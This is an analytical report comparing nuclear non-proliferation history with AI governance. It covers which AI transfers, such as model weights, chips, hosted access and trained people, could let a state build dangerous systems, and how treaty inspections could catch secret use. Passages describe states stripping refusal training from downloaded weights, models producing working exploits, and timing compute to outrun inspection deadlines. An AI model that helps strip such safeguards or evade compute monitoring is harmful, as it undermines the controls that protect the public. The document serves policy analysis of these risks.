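Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked a narrower question than Fuhrmann, which was whether states that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. He left out research reactors, which are smaller and do not generate electricity, and he ignored agreements that never led to construction. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor.

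Miller's data had one entry for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. He recorded whether the country had a power reactor and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons the following year. He counted a country as pursuing weapons if its cabinet decided to do so, if it moved towards making one, or if it developed technology with no other use. Looking a year ahead reduced the risk of concluding that a reactor had led to a weapons programme when it had been built for a programme that already existed.

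Countries started weapons programmes in 0.51% of the years when they had a power reactor operating or under construction (four starts in 780 country-years), compared with 0.20% of other years (11 in 5,418). If only finished reactors count, the rate was lower in years with a reactor (one start in 592 country-years, or 0.17%) than in years without one (14 in 5,606, or 0.25%).

Countries with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes it easier to build a bomb with or without a power station. When Miller controlled for income and industrial capacity, countries with a reactor in operation or under construction had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Across his nine main models, which used different measures and controls, the estimated effect of energy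 programmes was negative in seven and statistically indistinguishable from zero in all nine.

With so few programme starts, these models could easily miss a moderate effect. Miller acknowledges this but argues that a large effect should still have produced large, positive estimates, even if they were not statistically significant. Single countries also affect the estimates a great deal. Iran counts as a country with an energy programme because construction of its Bushehr power station began in 1975, but work there had stopped by the time its weapons programme began. In the model without economic controls, dropping Iran reduces the estimated odds ratio from about 2.7 to 2.1. Miller's result is therefore good evidence that power stations do not routinely lead to bombs, but weaker evidence that they have no effect.

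There is even less evidence on whether energy programmes help states finish a bomb. Of 17 weapons programmes since 1954, seven succeeded: four of the nine in countries with an energy programme and three of the eight in countries without one. North Korea is hard to classify. An American-led consortium began building a power reactor there in 2002 but stopped the next year, and Miller counts the country as having no energy programme. If it were counted as having one, the success rates would be five in ten and two in seven, which would look like fairly clear support for the conventional fear that energy programmes help states build weapons.

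Miller does not claim to have refuted the research on other kinds of aid. He suggests that reactors attract more attention than a training course or a cooperation agreement, and that a state with power stations has more to lose. The four studies can be compared directly:

| Study | Aid or technology counted | Association with weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | All peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements | Recipients more likely to start programmes and to get the bomb |
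| Kroenig | Enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs | Greater likelihood of proliferation |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle | Greater likelihood of proliferation |
| Miller | Power reactors operating or under construction | No clear increase in either |

If Miller is right about the reason, small and scattered transfers of knowledge may be riskier than they look, and some large transfers may be safer. A supplier that approved a hundred fellowships with little review but debated one power station for years would have its priorities partly wrong.

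### How a civilian programme can restrain a state

Miller offers two explanations for why the extra technical ability does not lead to more weapons. A state with nuclear power stations is easier to watch, and punishment would hurt it more.

When a country builds power reactors, foreign engineers work at its sites, it buys parts from abroad, and inspectors usually visit. Miller used 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons to test whether this helps intelligence agencies judge weapons programmes. The assessments underestimated the programme 51.5% of the time when the country had no power reactor operating or under construction, but only 14.8% of the time when it had one. Assessments of countries with reactors were not much more accurate overall, because they overestimated the programme 48.1% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the other countries. The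 reactors therefore seem mainly to have made American analysts more suspicious. Governments also choose which assessments to declassify and may prefer to keep embarrassing ones secret.

States pursuing weapons also faced American sanctions in 29% of country-years when they had an energy programme, compared with 8.9% when they did not. Sanctions could hurt because few countries make reactor fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

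Sweden designed its civilian nuclear programme as a route to a bomb, but relying on American materials made the programme an obstacle to building one. Its power reactors were to use heavy water from the United States, and making plutonium for weapons in them would have violated the spirit of the agreement under which Sweden had obtained the water. By 1963, Swedish officials had also concluded that reactors fuelled with American enriched uranium made more financial sense. Those reactors produced plutonium less suited to weapons and came with American inspections. The United States kept the price of the fuel low to encourage such choices. Sweden also had other reasons to give up the bomb.

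Taiwan faced the same pressure more openly. It imported over 80% of its energy and hoped nuclear power would reduce its dependence on oil. At a 1977 meeting about American demands over the nuclear programme, most officials said Taiwan had to accept them because reactors would soon provide half its electricity and Washington controlled the fuel. Threats to its security and aid also influenced the decision. Miller treats friendly states such as Sweden and Taiwan as easy cases for his argument because they depended on the United States in other ways.

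These restraints did not always work. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired weapons while running energy programmes. France had chosen reactors that could make weapons-grade plutonium without foreign supplies, and the United States never threatened it with sanctions. The United States did impose sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, but waived them when other interests seemed more important. South African leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they gave up the bomb. A threat to cut off supplies can therefore work only against a state that depends on them, and only if other governments are willing to carry it out and to relent once the state complies.

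Civilian programmes have also left many states with latent weapons capability. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. He considers this far better than having 15 more nuclear powers, since a state without a bomb cannot start a nuclear war. This is less reassuring if a state can turn latent capability into the prohibited technology before others can respond.

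Refusing to supply nuclear power stations would still have left states with other ways to build a bomb. Israel, North Korea and Syria all built secret reactors without a public energy programme, and Miller cites research suggesting that a state with modest technical skill could build centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, without being noticed. He therefore advises the United States to sell more reactors, because it loses influence over governments that buy them elsewhere or work in secret.

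### India, Iraq and Iran

India is the clearest case of a state building a weapon directly from civilian aid. According to the University of British Columbia's *Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2016), India acquired reactors and reprocessing technology from Canada and the United States. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not yet exist and the contract gave no one a right to inspect. CIRUS started up in 1960, and by the mid-1960s India had its own plant for separating plutonium from the spent fuel. Meanwhile, more than a thousand Indian scientists had trained at American nuclear institutions.

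On 18 May 1974, the date Warburg gives, India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. Canada had warned in 1971 that it would regard any explosion as a breach of the promise. India replied that its explosion was peaceful, the kind engineers might use to dig a harbour. The contract did not rule out such explosions clearly enough to settle the argument. In *India's Nuclear Test*, a letter to the magazine *Worldview* that year, a reader conceded that India might be legally right, but said that this was not what had disturbed people around the world.

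Canada stopped its nuclear aid within days of the test. According to *Taking stock* (Ghoshroy, 2016), the ban on nuclear trade with India lasted 34 years, until the American exemption ended it, although American fuel for one older power station kept arriving for some years after the test. The cut-off slowed India's civilian power programme, but India kept the knowledge it had gained. Indian engineers finished a power reactor that Canada had been helping to build, then built more of the same type. CIRUS ran until 2010, and in 1985 they also started up a larger research reactor based on it that could make more plutonium.

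CIRUS was a research reactor, so Miller's measure would not count it. The case fits Fuhrmann's broader definition of aid much better. India's fear of China already gave it a reason to want weapons, so the aid did not create that interest. But the aid did give India plutonium years before India could have built a comparable reactor alone.

France sold Iraq a research reactor, usually called Osirak, in 1976, and Italy supplied laboratories for handling radioactive material. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, before it had started up, so it never produced material for a bomb. Iraq was a party to the NPT, so the reactor was subject to inspection, and experts still disagree about whether it could have produced enough plutonium for a weapon without inspectors or French technicians noticing. Other inspected programmes have faced similar threats. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive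 War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that a good number of the nuclear programmes in his study of attacks were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards.

The bombing turned Iraq towards a secret programme. Its scientists, some of whom had trained abroad, worked on enriching uranium. One of their methods came from the American wartime bomb project, and its details had long been public. Miller reports that in 1983 the CIA identified no weapons programme and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to get a bomb by the 1990s. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon.

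Iraq also tried to build a weapon faster by using some of its civilian aid directly. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its French and Soviet reactor fuel. Iraq had held this fuel openly and lawfully, and inspectors who checked it at intervals of several months had found it all in place. The war stopped the work before Iraq could use the uranium in a weapon.

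The United States began supplying nuclear aid to Iran in the 1950s, when the Shah was an ally. It provided a small research reactor in Tehran, which started up in 1967, and highly enriched fuel for it. A West German company began building two power reactors at Bushehr in 1975, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to train several dozen Iranian engineers. US officials were worried about some of the Shah's plans and resisted his attempts to get reprocessing technology. The 1979 revolution replaced him with a government hostile to the United States, and the suppliers and many of the trained engineers left.

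The aid Iran received under the Shah was useful to the government that replaced him, but probably not decisive. Iran used the Tehran reactor for small, undeclared experiments in separating plutonium, which the IAEA learned about in 2003. The reactor's need for fuel later gave Iran a civilian reason to enrich uranium to nearly 20%, well above the level that power stations use. The new government also inherited a nuclear agency, some experienced staff and a half-built power station, which made a large nuclear programme easier to resume and defend. But Iran got its enrichment technology mainly from the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and the network's centrifuge designs originated with a European company.

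Suppliers gave India a reactor that made the plutonium for its bomb. Iraq mainly gained trained people and a stock of reactor fuel, while Iran gained institutions and a pretext for its nuclear work. Checking only whether recipients diverted the supplied equipment would therefore identify the problem in India but miss most of what happened in Iraq and Iran.

Adapting a civilian rocket to carry a nuclear warhead takes fewer changes than adapting a power station to make the material for one. India's space programme began with sounding rockets from abroad, which are small rockets that carry instruments into the upper atmosphere. The first one launched from Indian soil, in 1963, was American, and India later made a French model under licence. India also sent engineers to train at NASA. One of them, A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, led the project for India's first satellite launcher, the SLV-3, which reached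 orbit in 1980. Two years later he moved to the defence ministry's research organisation to run its missile programme. The Agni, a ballistic missile that India first tested in 1989, used a first stage derived from the SLV-3's. India did much of the development itself, so it is hard to say how much time the foreign training saved. But India moved people and the solid-fuel motor from its space programme to its missile programme without any theft or secret diversion.

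### The argument against the nuclear comparison

Many people who study AI think nuclear history offers few lessons for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI and nuclear technology differ in their range of uses, in how easily suppliers can keep them from others, and in how they confer power.

Weapons matter far more to world politics than any other use of nuclear technology, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI has uses in almost every industry, and even in armed forces, much of it will support decisions rather than fire weapons. Some people fear that AI models could teach an unskilled person to make weapons of mass destruction. The article treats this risk as serious but uncertain. It adds that having more people with physics doctorates can also make it easier for a country to build such weapons,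 yet governments do not regulate doctorates as though they were weapons.

The article's main argument is about supply. It describes the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. For nuclear weapons, that is plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and their production is highly concentrated. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to make their own. Better algorithms can also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. A trained model is software that can be copied indefinitely, and its owner often wants to distribute it widely. If freely available models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, tight control of the most advanced models would not affect most of the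 important uses.

The article points out that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's power, whereas the value of an AI system depends on how good it is compared with others. Superintelligence might change that by giving its creator a lasting lead, but the article calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, add that inspections would be much harder for AI than for nuclear material. Plutonium, tritium and highly enriched uranium give off measurable signatures, so a routine inspection can reveal secret work from a tiny trace. Software leaves no similar trace. They also said, in June 2023, that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. That judgement concerns whether an agreement is needed, and software would be just as hard to inspect if the risk were certain.

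Both articles recommend models other than the IAEA, including drug regulators that approve products in stages, international standards bodies such as those for aviation and telecommunications, and the UN's climate science panel. Trager and colleagues' plan to certify whole jurisdictions is closer to these models than to the IAEA.

The critics make a strong case that no AI agreement could copy the nuclear regime. Their argument also implies that if anyone can get a technology, offering it to a state as a side benefit adds little danger, but threatening to withhold it gives little leverage. Both the danger and the leverage increase with scarcity. Freely downloadable models are at the low end of scarcity and reactor fuel is at the high end. Advanced chips are somewhere in between and may become less scarce over time.

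### What the nuclear record suggests for AI

Miller's account of restraint depends on features that some AI transfers share and others lack. A nuclear power station uses up its fuel, so the supplier can apply pressure at every delivery. Hosted access to AI gives the supplier similar control, but a data centre that the recipient owns can run for years after the last delivery, which leaves the supplier with less leverage. India and South Africa show that even a dependent state may ignore the threat of a cut-off if it doubts that others will carry out the threat or reward compliance.

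AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear technology. India took 25 years after starting up CIRUS to start up a larger reactor based on it, and Indian engineers had to make or buy every part. Khan's centrifuge designs were easy to copy, but Iran still had to build thousands of working centrifuges. A copy of a model's weights already works, so a state with enough chips can run it the same day. Training people is the closest parallel between the two fields, because in both, engineers take home knowledge that the supplier can't take back.

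A handful of countries build reactors, and fewer companies make the most advanced chips, but many more organisations publish AI models or research. An agreement could therefore restrict chip sales in some of the ways that nuclear exporters restrict theirs, but it probably could not restrict the supply of models in the same way.

Civilian uses of AI would also be harder for an agreement to separate from dangerous ones than civilian uses of nuclear technology. Power stations generally run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons normally need about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. However, a state that has enriched uranium to 5% has already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach 90%, and can use the same machines for the rest. A state with only one power station still invites suspicion if it wants a reprocessing plant, because the plant makes no economic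 sense, but a government that wants more AI chips nearly always has a plausible reason. The same hardware can train a model to translate school textbooks or to find weaknesses in other countries' computer networks, and one general model may do both. Inspectors could measure the size of a training run, as Scher and colleagues propose, but size is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

The biggest difference between nuclear technology and AI may be how quickly a state could misuse it. India's nuclear explosion came fourteen years after the CIRUS reactor started up, and Iraq had been working in secret for about ten years when the Gulf War stopped it. Those delays gave other governments time to notice, argue and apply pressure, though they often wasted it. A party that leaves the NPT must give three months' notice, which is short compared with the time it takes to build an enrichment plant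 from nothing. But a state with a large data centre, trained staff and a published method might be able to finish a prohibited AI training run within a similar notice period.

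## Which AI transfers would let a recipient build dangerous systems?

A state gains little from receiving an AI model similar to one it can already download. The baseline for judging a transfer is therefore the gap in capability between the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access.

### What any state can already download

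Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capability index. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap in scores was about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Tests of hacking ability tend to show a longer lag. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months.

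AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached similar conclusions in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It rated the model's hacking ability close to that of a closed model from four months earlier, and its overall ability close to that of one from six months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the successor GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking in October.

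Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests, so these figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The newest figures differ. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the same model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives it 47 points on a broad index where the leading closed model has 65, and warns that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months. Three to nine months seems a fair range for the lag in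 general ability at the end of 2026.

A lag of a few months can still leave a wide gap on the hardest tasks. The two institutes tested an earlier Kimi model together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a benchmark of how far a model can get in exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the test, and a state holding the weights could use the models in roughly the same condition. A copy of one of those models could be far more useful to an attacker than any model available for download.

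### Applications and hosted access

A finished application does one job. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, for example, turns speech into text in 40 languages and runs on a single chip, PYMNTS reports. A clinic could use such a program to keep records, and a repressive government could use it to transcribe tapped phone calls, but nobody can turn it into a system that attacks computer networks. Clare and colleagues consider applications for development goals such as health and education promising and low-risk enough to fund immediately. An application needs more scrutiny if it lets users send any question to a general model.

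Hosted access to a general model offers much more, because the recipient's engineers can use it to write software, answer scientific questions and find mistakes in their own AI experiments. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions and troubleshooting laboratory work. In 2025, models also began to complete hacking tasks that typically require ten years' experience. These results do not show that a user could make a weapon, which also takes materials and practical skill.

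The supplier can block dangerous requests or end access. A recipient that loses access can fall back on open-weight models, so at present a cut-off sets it back by several months. The recipient also keeps the software and answers it has already obtained.

It can use those answers to train its own model, a method called distillation, with a fraction of the compute the original required. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which came out little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and performed about as well. She writes that many people believe DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how, acquired through distillation or informal conversations in Silicon Valley. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

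Suppliers can make distillation harder by detecting it or by hiding the steps of a model's reasoning. Distillation also has limits, which The Decoder suggests may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on the hardest hacking tasks. One plausible reason is that a model trained on another's answers mainly learns the skills those answers show, and suppliers try to block answers that would help with an attack.

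Hosted compute carries a different risk, because the customer can run its own programs. Clare and colleagues distinguish services that give direct access to remote hardware from platforms with ready-made tools for building applications. Direct access would let a recipient train almost any model the rented chips could handle, while a platform would restrict the recipient more.

A supplier can end either service, which can set the customer back. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported claims that Z.ai had delayed releases because American restrictions had reduced its access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres elsewhere in Asia. But ending a contract does not recover a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded. To stop customers from obtaining a dangerous model this way, the supplier would have to check what they are training or keep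 the resulting weights on its own machines.

### A copy of the weights

A state that has a model's weights can use the model unobserved and, according to AISI, can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. That training may not stop much even if it is left in place. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused to develop working attacks in ten technical exercises.

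How many copies of a model a state can run depends on its chips. Producing one token, a short piece of text, takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight the model uses. Suppose a model uses 50 billion weights per token, and a state has 1,000 chips that each achieve 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The chips could together produce a million tokens a second, enough for 20,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Memory limits would probably reduce this considerably, but a government could still have thousands of copies searching foreign networks for weaknesses.

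Attempting a cyberattack with an open-weight model can be cheap. One of AISI's simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A single long attempt by GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, and one by DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. Neither model got very far on average, and the simulated network had no active defenders. Results outside such simulations are more worrying. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

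A state could also use many copies of a model for AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to automate such research could lead to rapid gains in capability. But the copies would need to test their ideas by training models, and these experiments would use chips that the copies also need to run. It is uncertain how much today's open-weight models could add to a small national programme.

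A state can keep transferred weights indefinitely, but their advantage over freely available models may be temporary. If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed models by three to nine months, a state that receives the best closed model today will have less than a year before anyone can download an equally capable one.

### Chips and data centres

A data centre's total computing power gives a rough idea of what its owner could train. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, and a training run uses 40% of that speed. In one day of 86,400 seconds, 1,000 chips would perform

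1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²² operations.

They would reach 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 29 days. At the 2025 price cited by Scher and colleagues, the chips would cost about $31 million, not counting the building or the electricity supply.

The same 1,000 chips would need about 40 years to match the training of Grok 4, a closed model that the American company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but marks the figure as speculative. A group of 100,000 chips would need about 145 days. Egan describes plans for the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced chips a year. One year's imports could match that training in 29 days, even if they were no faster than the chips in this example. Training with less precise arithmetic, as some developers do, can roughly halve all these times.

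A small data centre is more dangerous than the figure of 40 years suggests. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 86 times fewer than Grok 4's. The 1,000 chips could perform that many operations in about 168 days, and 1,900 chips could do it in 90 days, the notice period for leaving the NPT.

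Part of that difference may come from an inefficient training run at xAI or from distillation at Moonshot. The totals also leave out the experiments that developers do before a large run. A state would gain little by repeating Moonshot's work, since it can download the finished model and get more from its chips by training that model further. An additional run with 1% of Kimi K2.5's operations would take the 1,000 chips less than two days. That run could remove safeguards or improve the model at a particular task, but it probably wouldn't bring the model up to the current frontier.

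The computing needed for a given capability also falls each year, but estimates of how fast differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the number of operations required halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Egan also gives the eight-month rate. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. The table applies these rates to a model that would take the 1,000 chips 40 years to train today, and shows how long the training would take with the methods available in three years.

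| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Basis | Training time with 1,000 chips after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Halving every 14 months | 6.7 years |
| 2.8 times | Halving every eight months | 21 months |
| 3 times | Round figure close to the central estimate | 18 months |
| 4 times | Amodei's guess | 7 months |
| 5.3 times | Halving every five months | 3 months |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) later found that much of the improvement came from methods that help most in very large training runs, and that developers of small models had gained far less. If that continues, a state with 1,000 chips would probably be nearer the top of the table than the bottom. It may also have to wait for other developers to publish their best methods.

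The range of estimates in the table makes it hard to choose a safe number of chips to transfer. The same data centre would need nearly seven years to train a given system under the slowest estimate and about three months under the fastest. A fixed cap on chips could therefore become too loose while the equipment is still in use, unless inspectors could lower it.

Chips remain useful for several years, although some will fail, and the supplier has little hope of getting them back without the recipient's consent.

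### Chip-making equipment

Chipmaking equipment is less dangerous in the short term than chips, because a factory must combine highly specialised machines with materials, design software and experienced engineers. Some of these inputs come from a single supplier. Clare and colleagues mention the Dutch company ASML, which dominates the market for the machines that print circuit patterns. They think chip manufacturing is likely to succeed only in places that already have some advanced industry.

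Making advanced AI chips takes great effort even for a frontier state like China. Egan reports that China has put close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a single state fund, yet its AI developers still prize Nvidia's chips. One of them, DeepSeek, is trying to switch to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. A low-income state that received a few chip-printing machines would probably never make an advanced AI chip with them.

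If a recipient did succeed, it would no longer depend on foreign suppliers for new chips. Suppliers then couldn't punish it by refusing the next sale, which is the main penalty in Belfield's plan. This effect could last for decades, because the recipient's engineers would still know how to run a factory even if suppliers withheld parts and servicing for the machines.

Clare and colleagues suggest that developing countries may have a better chance in other parts of the industry, such as packaging and assembling chips or building data centres. Packaging finished chips for export would create jobs without giving the country its own supply of chips, because the parts would still come from abroad. This would be safer to offer than a chip factory. However, advanced packaging is a difficult step in making AI chips, and learning it could help a state that already makes the other parts.

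### Methods, data and people

Better training methods let a state do more with the chips it has. A method that halves the operations needed to train a model has the same effect as doubling the size of the data centre, and the supplier cannot take it back. The method is almost useless to a state with no chips. Clare and colleagues note that even when developers publish their methods, few organisations have the resources to train an advanced model with them.

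The risk from data depends mainly on what is in it. The Aya project collected text in dozens of under-represented languages, which can help local developers but would do very little for a weapons programme. General training data poses more risk. Some known collections contain more than 15 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 128 million books, and receiving a carefully filtered one would save a state years of work. Developers also use strong models to write training material for new ones, so a state with hosted access to a strong model can use it to produce data.

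Trained people make the other transfers useful. They can adapt published methods, keep a large training run going when machines fail, and recognise why an experiment did not work. Some of this knowledge goes out of date quickly.

Trained people may also move abroad. Clare and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2022 only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there, and leading companies pay their top researchers over $1 million a year. A programme that trained 100 engineers from a poor country might therefore leave it with about 20. A new data centre with interesting work and good salaries could keep more of them at home. A supplier that judges training and hardware separately could therefore underestimate how much the two together add to a state's latent capability.

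### Money

At the price above, $31 million would buy 1,000 chips if suppliers agreed to sell them. If export controls blocked the sale, a government could hire foreign researchers, rent compute or pay for large-scale use of open-weight models. At the price AISI gave for GLM-5.2, $1 million would pay for more than 20,000 long hacking attempts.

Cash would change little for a rich state such as the United Arab Emirates, which is limited mainly by what suppliers will sell it. A low-income state could do much more with the same amount but would struggle to turn it into an advanced AI programme quickly. Donors could fund a particular project or pay citizens directly, but the government could still spend the money this frees in its budget on AI.

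### The transfers compared

The table assumes that the recipient gets one transfer and nothing else.

| Transfer | What the recipient can newly do | What it still lacks | How long the gain lasts | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished applications | Perform a specific task | General capability | As long as the service or copy works | Yes, if hosted |
| Hosted access to a model | Use a frontier model within the supplier's limits | Weights and freedom from monitoring | Until access ends, except for saved answers and software | Mostly |
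| Hosted compute | Train and run its own models | Its own hardware, expertise | Until the contract ends, longer for any weights it has downloaded | Compute yes, downloaded weights no |
| Model weights | Use and modify a model in secret | Chips to run many copies, means to train a successor | Indefinitely, but the lead over open models may fade in months | No |
| Owned chips and data centres | Train, modify and run models without permission | Skilled people, the best methods, replacement chips | Several years | Rarely |
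| Chip-making equipment | Begin building a chip industry | Other machines, materials, experienced engineers | Decades if the industry succeeds | Rarely, but servicing can stop |
| Training methods and data | Get more capability from each chip | Chips and skilled people | Permanently, though methods go out of date | No |
| Trained people | Use and improve the other resources | Chips, and often jobs to keep them at home | Up to a whole career | No |
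| Money | Buy what others will sell | Willing sellers | As long as whatever it buys | Future payments only |

### When a transfer adds much

Clare and colleagues note that one resource may be of little use without the others. The most dangerous transfer to a state is therefore likely to be whatever it lacks most. India has many engineers and comparatively few advanced chips, so a large data centre would probably add more to its capability than another programme to train engineers. The United Arab Emirates can pay for chips and is importing them, so experienced researchers and unpublished methods might help it more. A low-income state lacks nearly everything, so a few hundred chips would add little to its own ability to build a dangerous system, although a foreign developer might want to use them.

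Several suppliers could also, without intending to, jointly give a recipient everything it needs to build a dangerous system. One might train engineers, another finance a data centre and a third share its methods, each correctly judging its own contribution to be harmless on its own. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to report their transfers to a shared register, and by requiring an assessment of what the recipient could do with all of them together.

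The danger also depends on which models, if any, already have the capability that an agreement is trying to contain. If open-weight models have it, supplying another model changes little, but supplying chips could let a state use the capability on a much larger scale. If only closed models have it, as seems true of the most advanced hacking, a copy of the weights is the most dangerous transfer because the state gets the capability at once. If no model has it yet, weights alone are not enough, and a recipient would also need a large amount of compute and the people and methods to develop it.

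Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list among their unanswered research questions how long a state would need, from different starting points, to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability. Without those estimates, negotiators cannot know whether a state that left an agreement would need three months or ten years to do any of these things.

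An agreement could also raise the value of the transfers it uses to attract members. At present, a closed model gives its holder a lead of only months because developers keep publishing better weights. If an agreement stopped the release of new open-weight models but allowed frontier development to continue under supervision, the best free models would stop improving, and each new closed model would give a recipient of its weights a larger and more lasting advantage. Negotiators who could safely approve a transfer of weights when the agreement began might have to refuse a similar request two years later.

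## How could transferred technology escape the agreement's controls, and what would stop it?

Technology that negotiators judge safe to transfer has to stay under control for years after delivery. The recipient might use the equipment in secret, sell or rent it to a non-party, or lose it to thieves. Its trained engineers might leave for jobs elsewhere, or its government might withdraw from the agreement and keep everything. Some tools against these risks are already in use, but mostly to enforce American export controls, since there is no AI agreement to enforce.

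| Route of escape | Tools in use, December 2026 | Tools in development or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Secret use by the recipient | Sales records, satellite images, informants | Resident inspectors, checks on what chips compute, inspections at short notice |
| Resale or remote rental | Export licences, customer checks, prosecutions, software that locates some chips | A legal duty to track all exported advanced chips |
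| Theft | Each company's own security | A common security standard that a site must meet before delivery |
| Departure of trained people | Secrecy laws, limits on work for some foreign companies | Interviews with researchers, asylum for whistleblowers |
| Withdrawal or seizure | Refusal of new sales, parts and servicing | A duty to give up hardware, chips that need renewed authorisation |

### Secret use inside the recipient state

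Inspectors would have an advantage with transferred chips, because the supplier knows how many it delivered and can provide the serial numbers. If a site received 1,000 chips and has 940, someone must account for the missing 60. Chips that the state bought elsewhere and never declared are harder to find.

Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. An earlier version of MIRI's draft treaty, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how inspectors could find out. The methods in its *Article VII* include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of electricity, heat and network traffic. The operator would also declare what the chips had computed, and the inspecting agency could repeat declared work on its own machines to check that the results matched.

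Inspectors and cameras could be in place soon, though nobody has tested these methods on a government determined to cheat. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that secure monitoring built into the chips will take two to five years, with less secure versions possible within months. Until the secure version is ready, members of an agreement would have to gather their chips at a limited number of sites where people could watch them.

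A large enough undeclared site may be detectable from its electricity use. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. If servers and cooling use as much again, 1,000 of these chips need about 1.4 megawatts, no more than a factory might use, while 100,000 need about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a grid operator. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

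Scher and colleagues would let any party question another about a suspicious site. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it, after which the accuser could ask for an inspection. In five days, 1,000 chips running as in the earlier examples would complete about a sixth of the 10²⁴ operations that the MIRI draft allows for a training run. With 100,000 chips, a state would pass the limit in seven hours, which would leave inspectors almost no time to catch the breach. They would have months to catch an attempt to train a model near the frontier, because the same 100,000 chips would need about 145 days to match the training of Grok 4.

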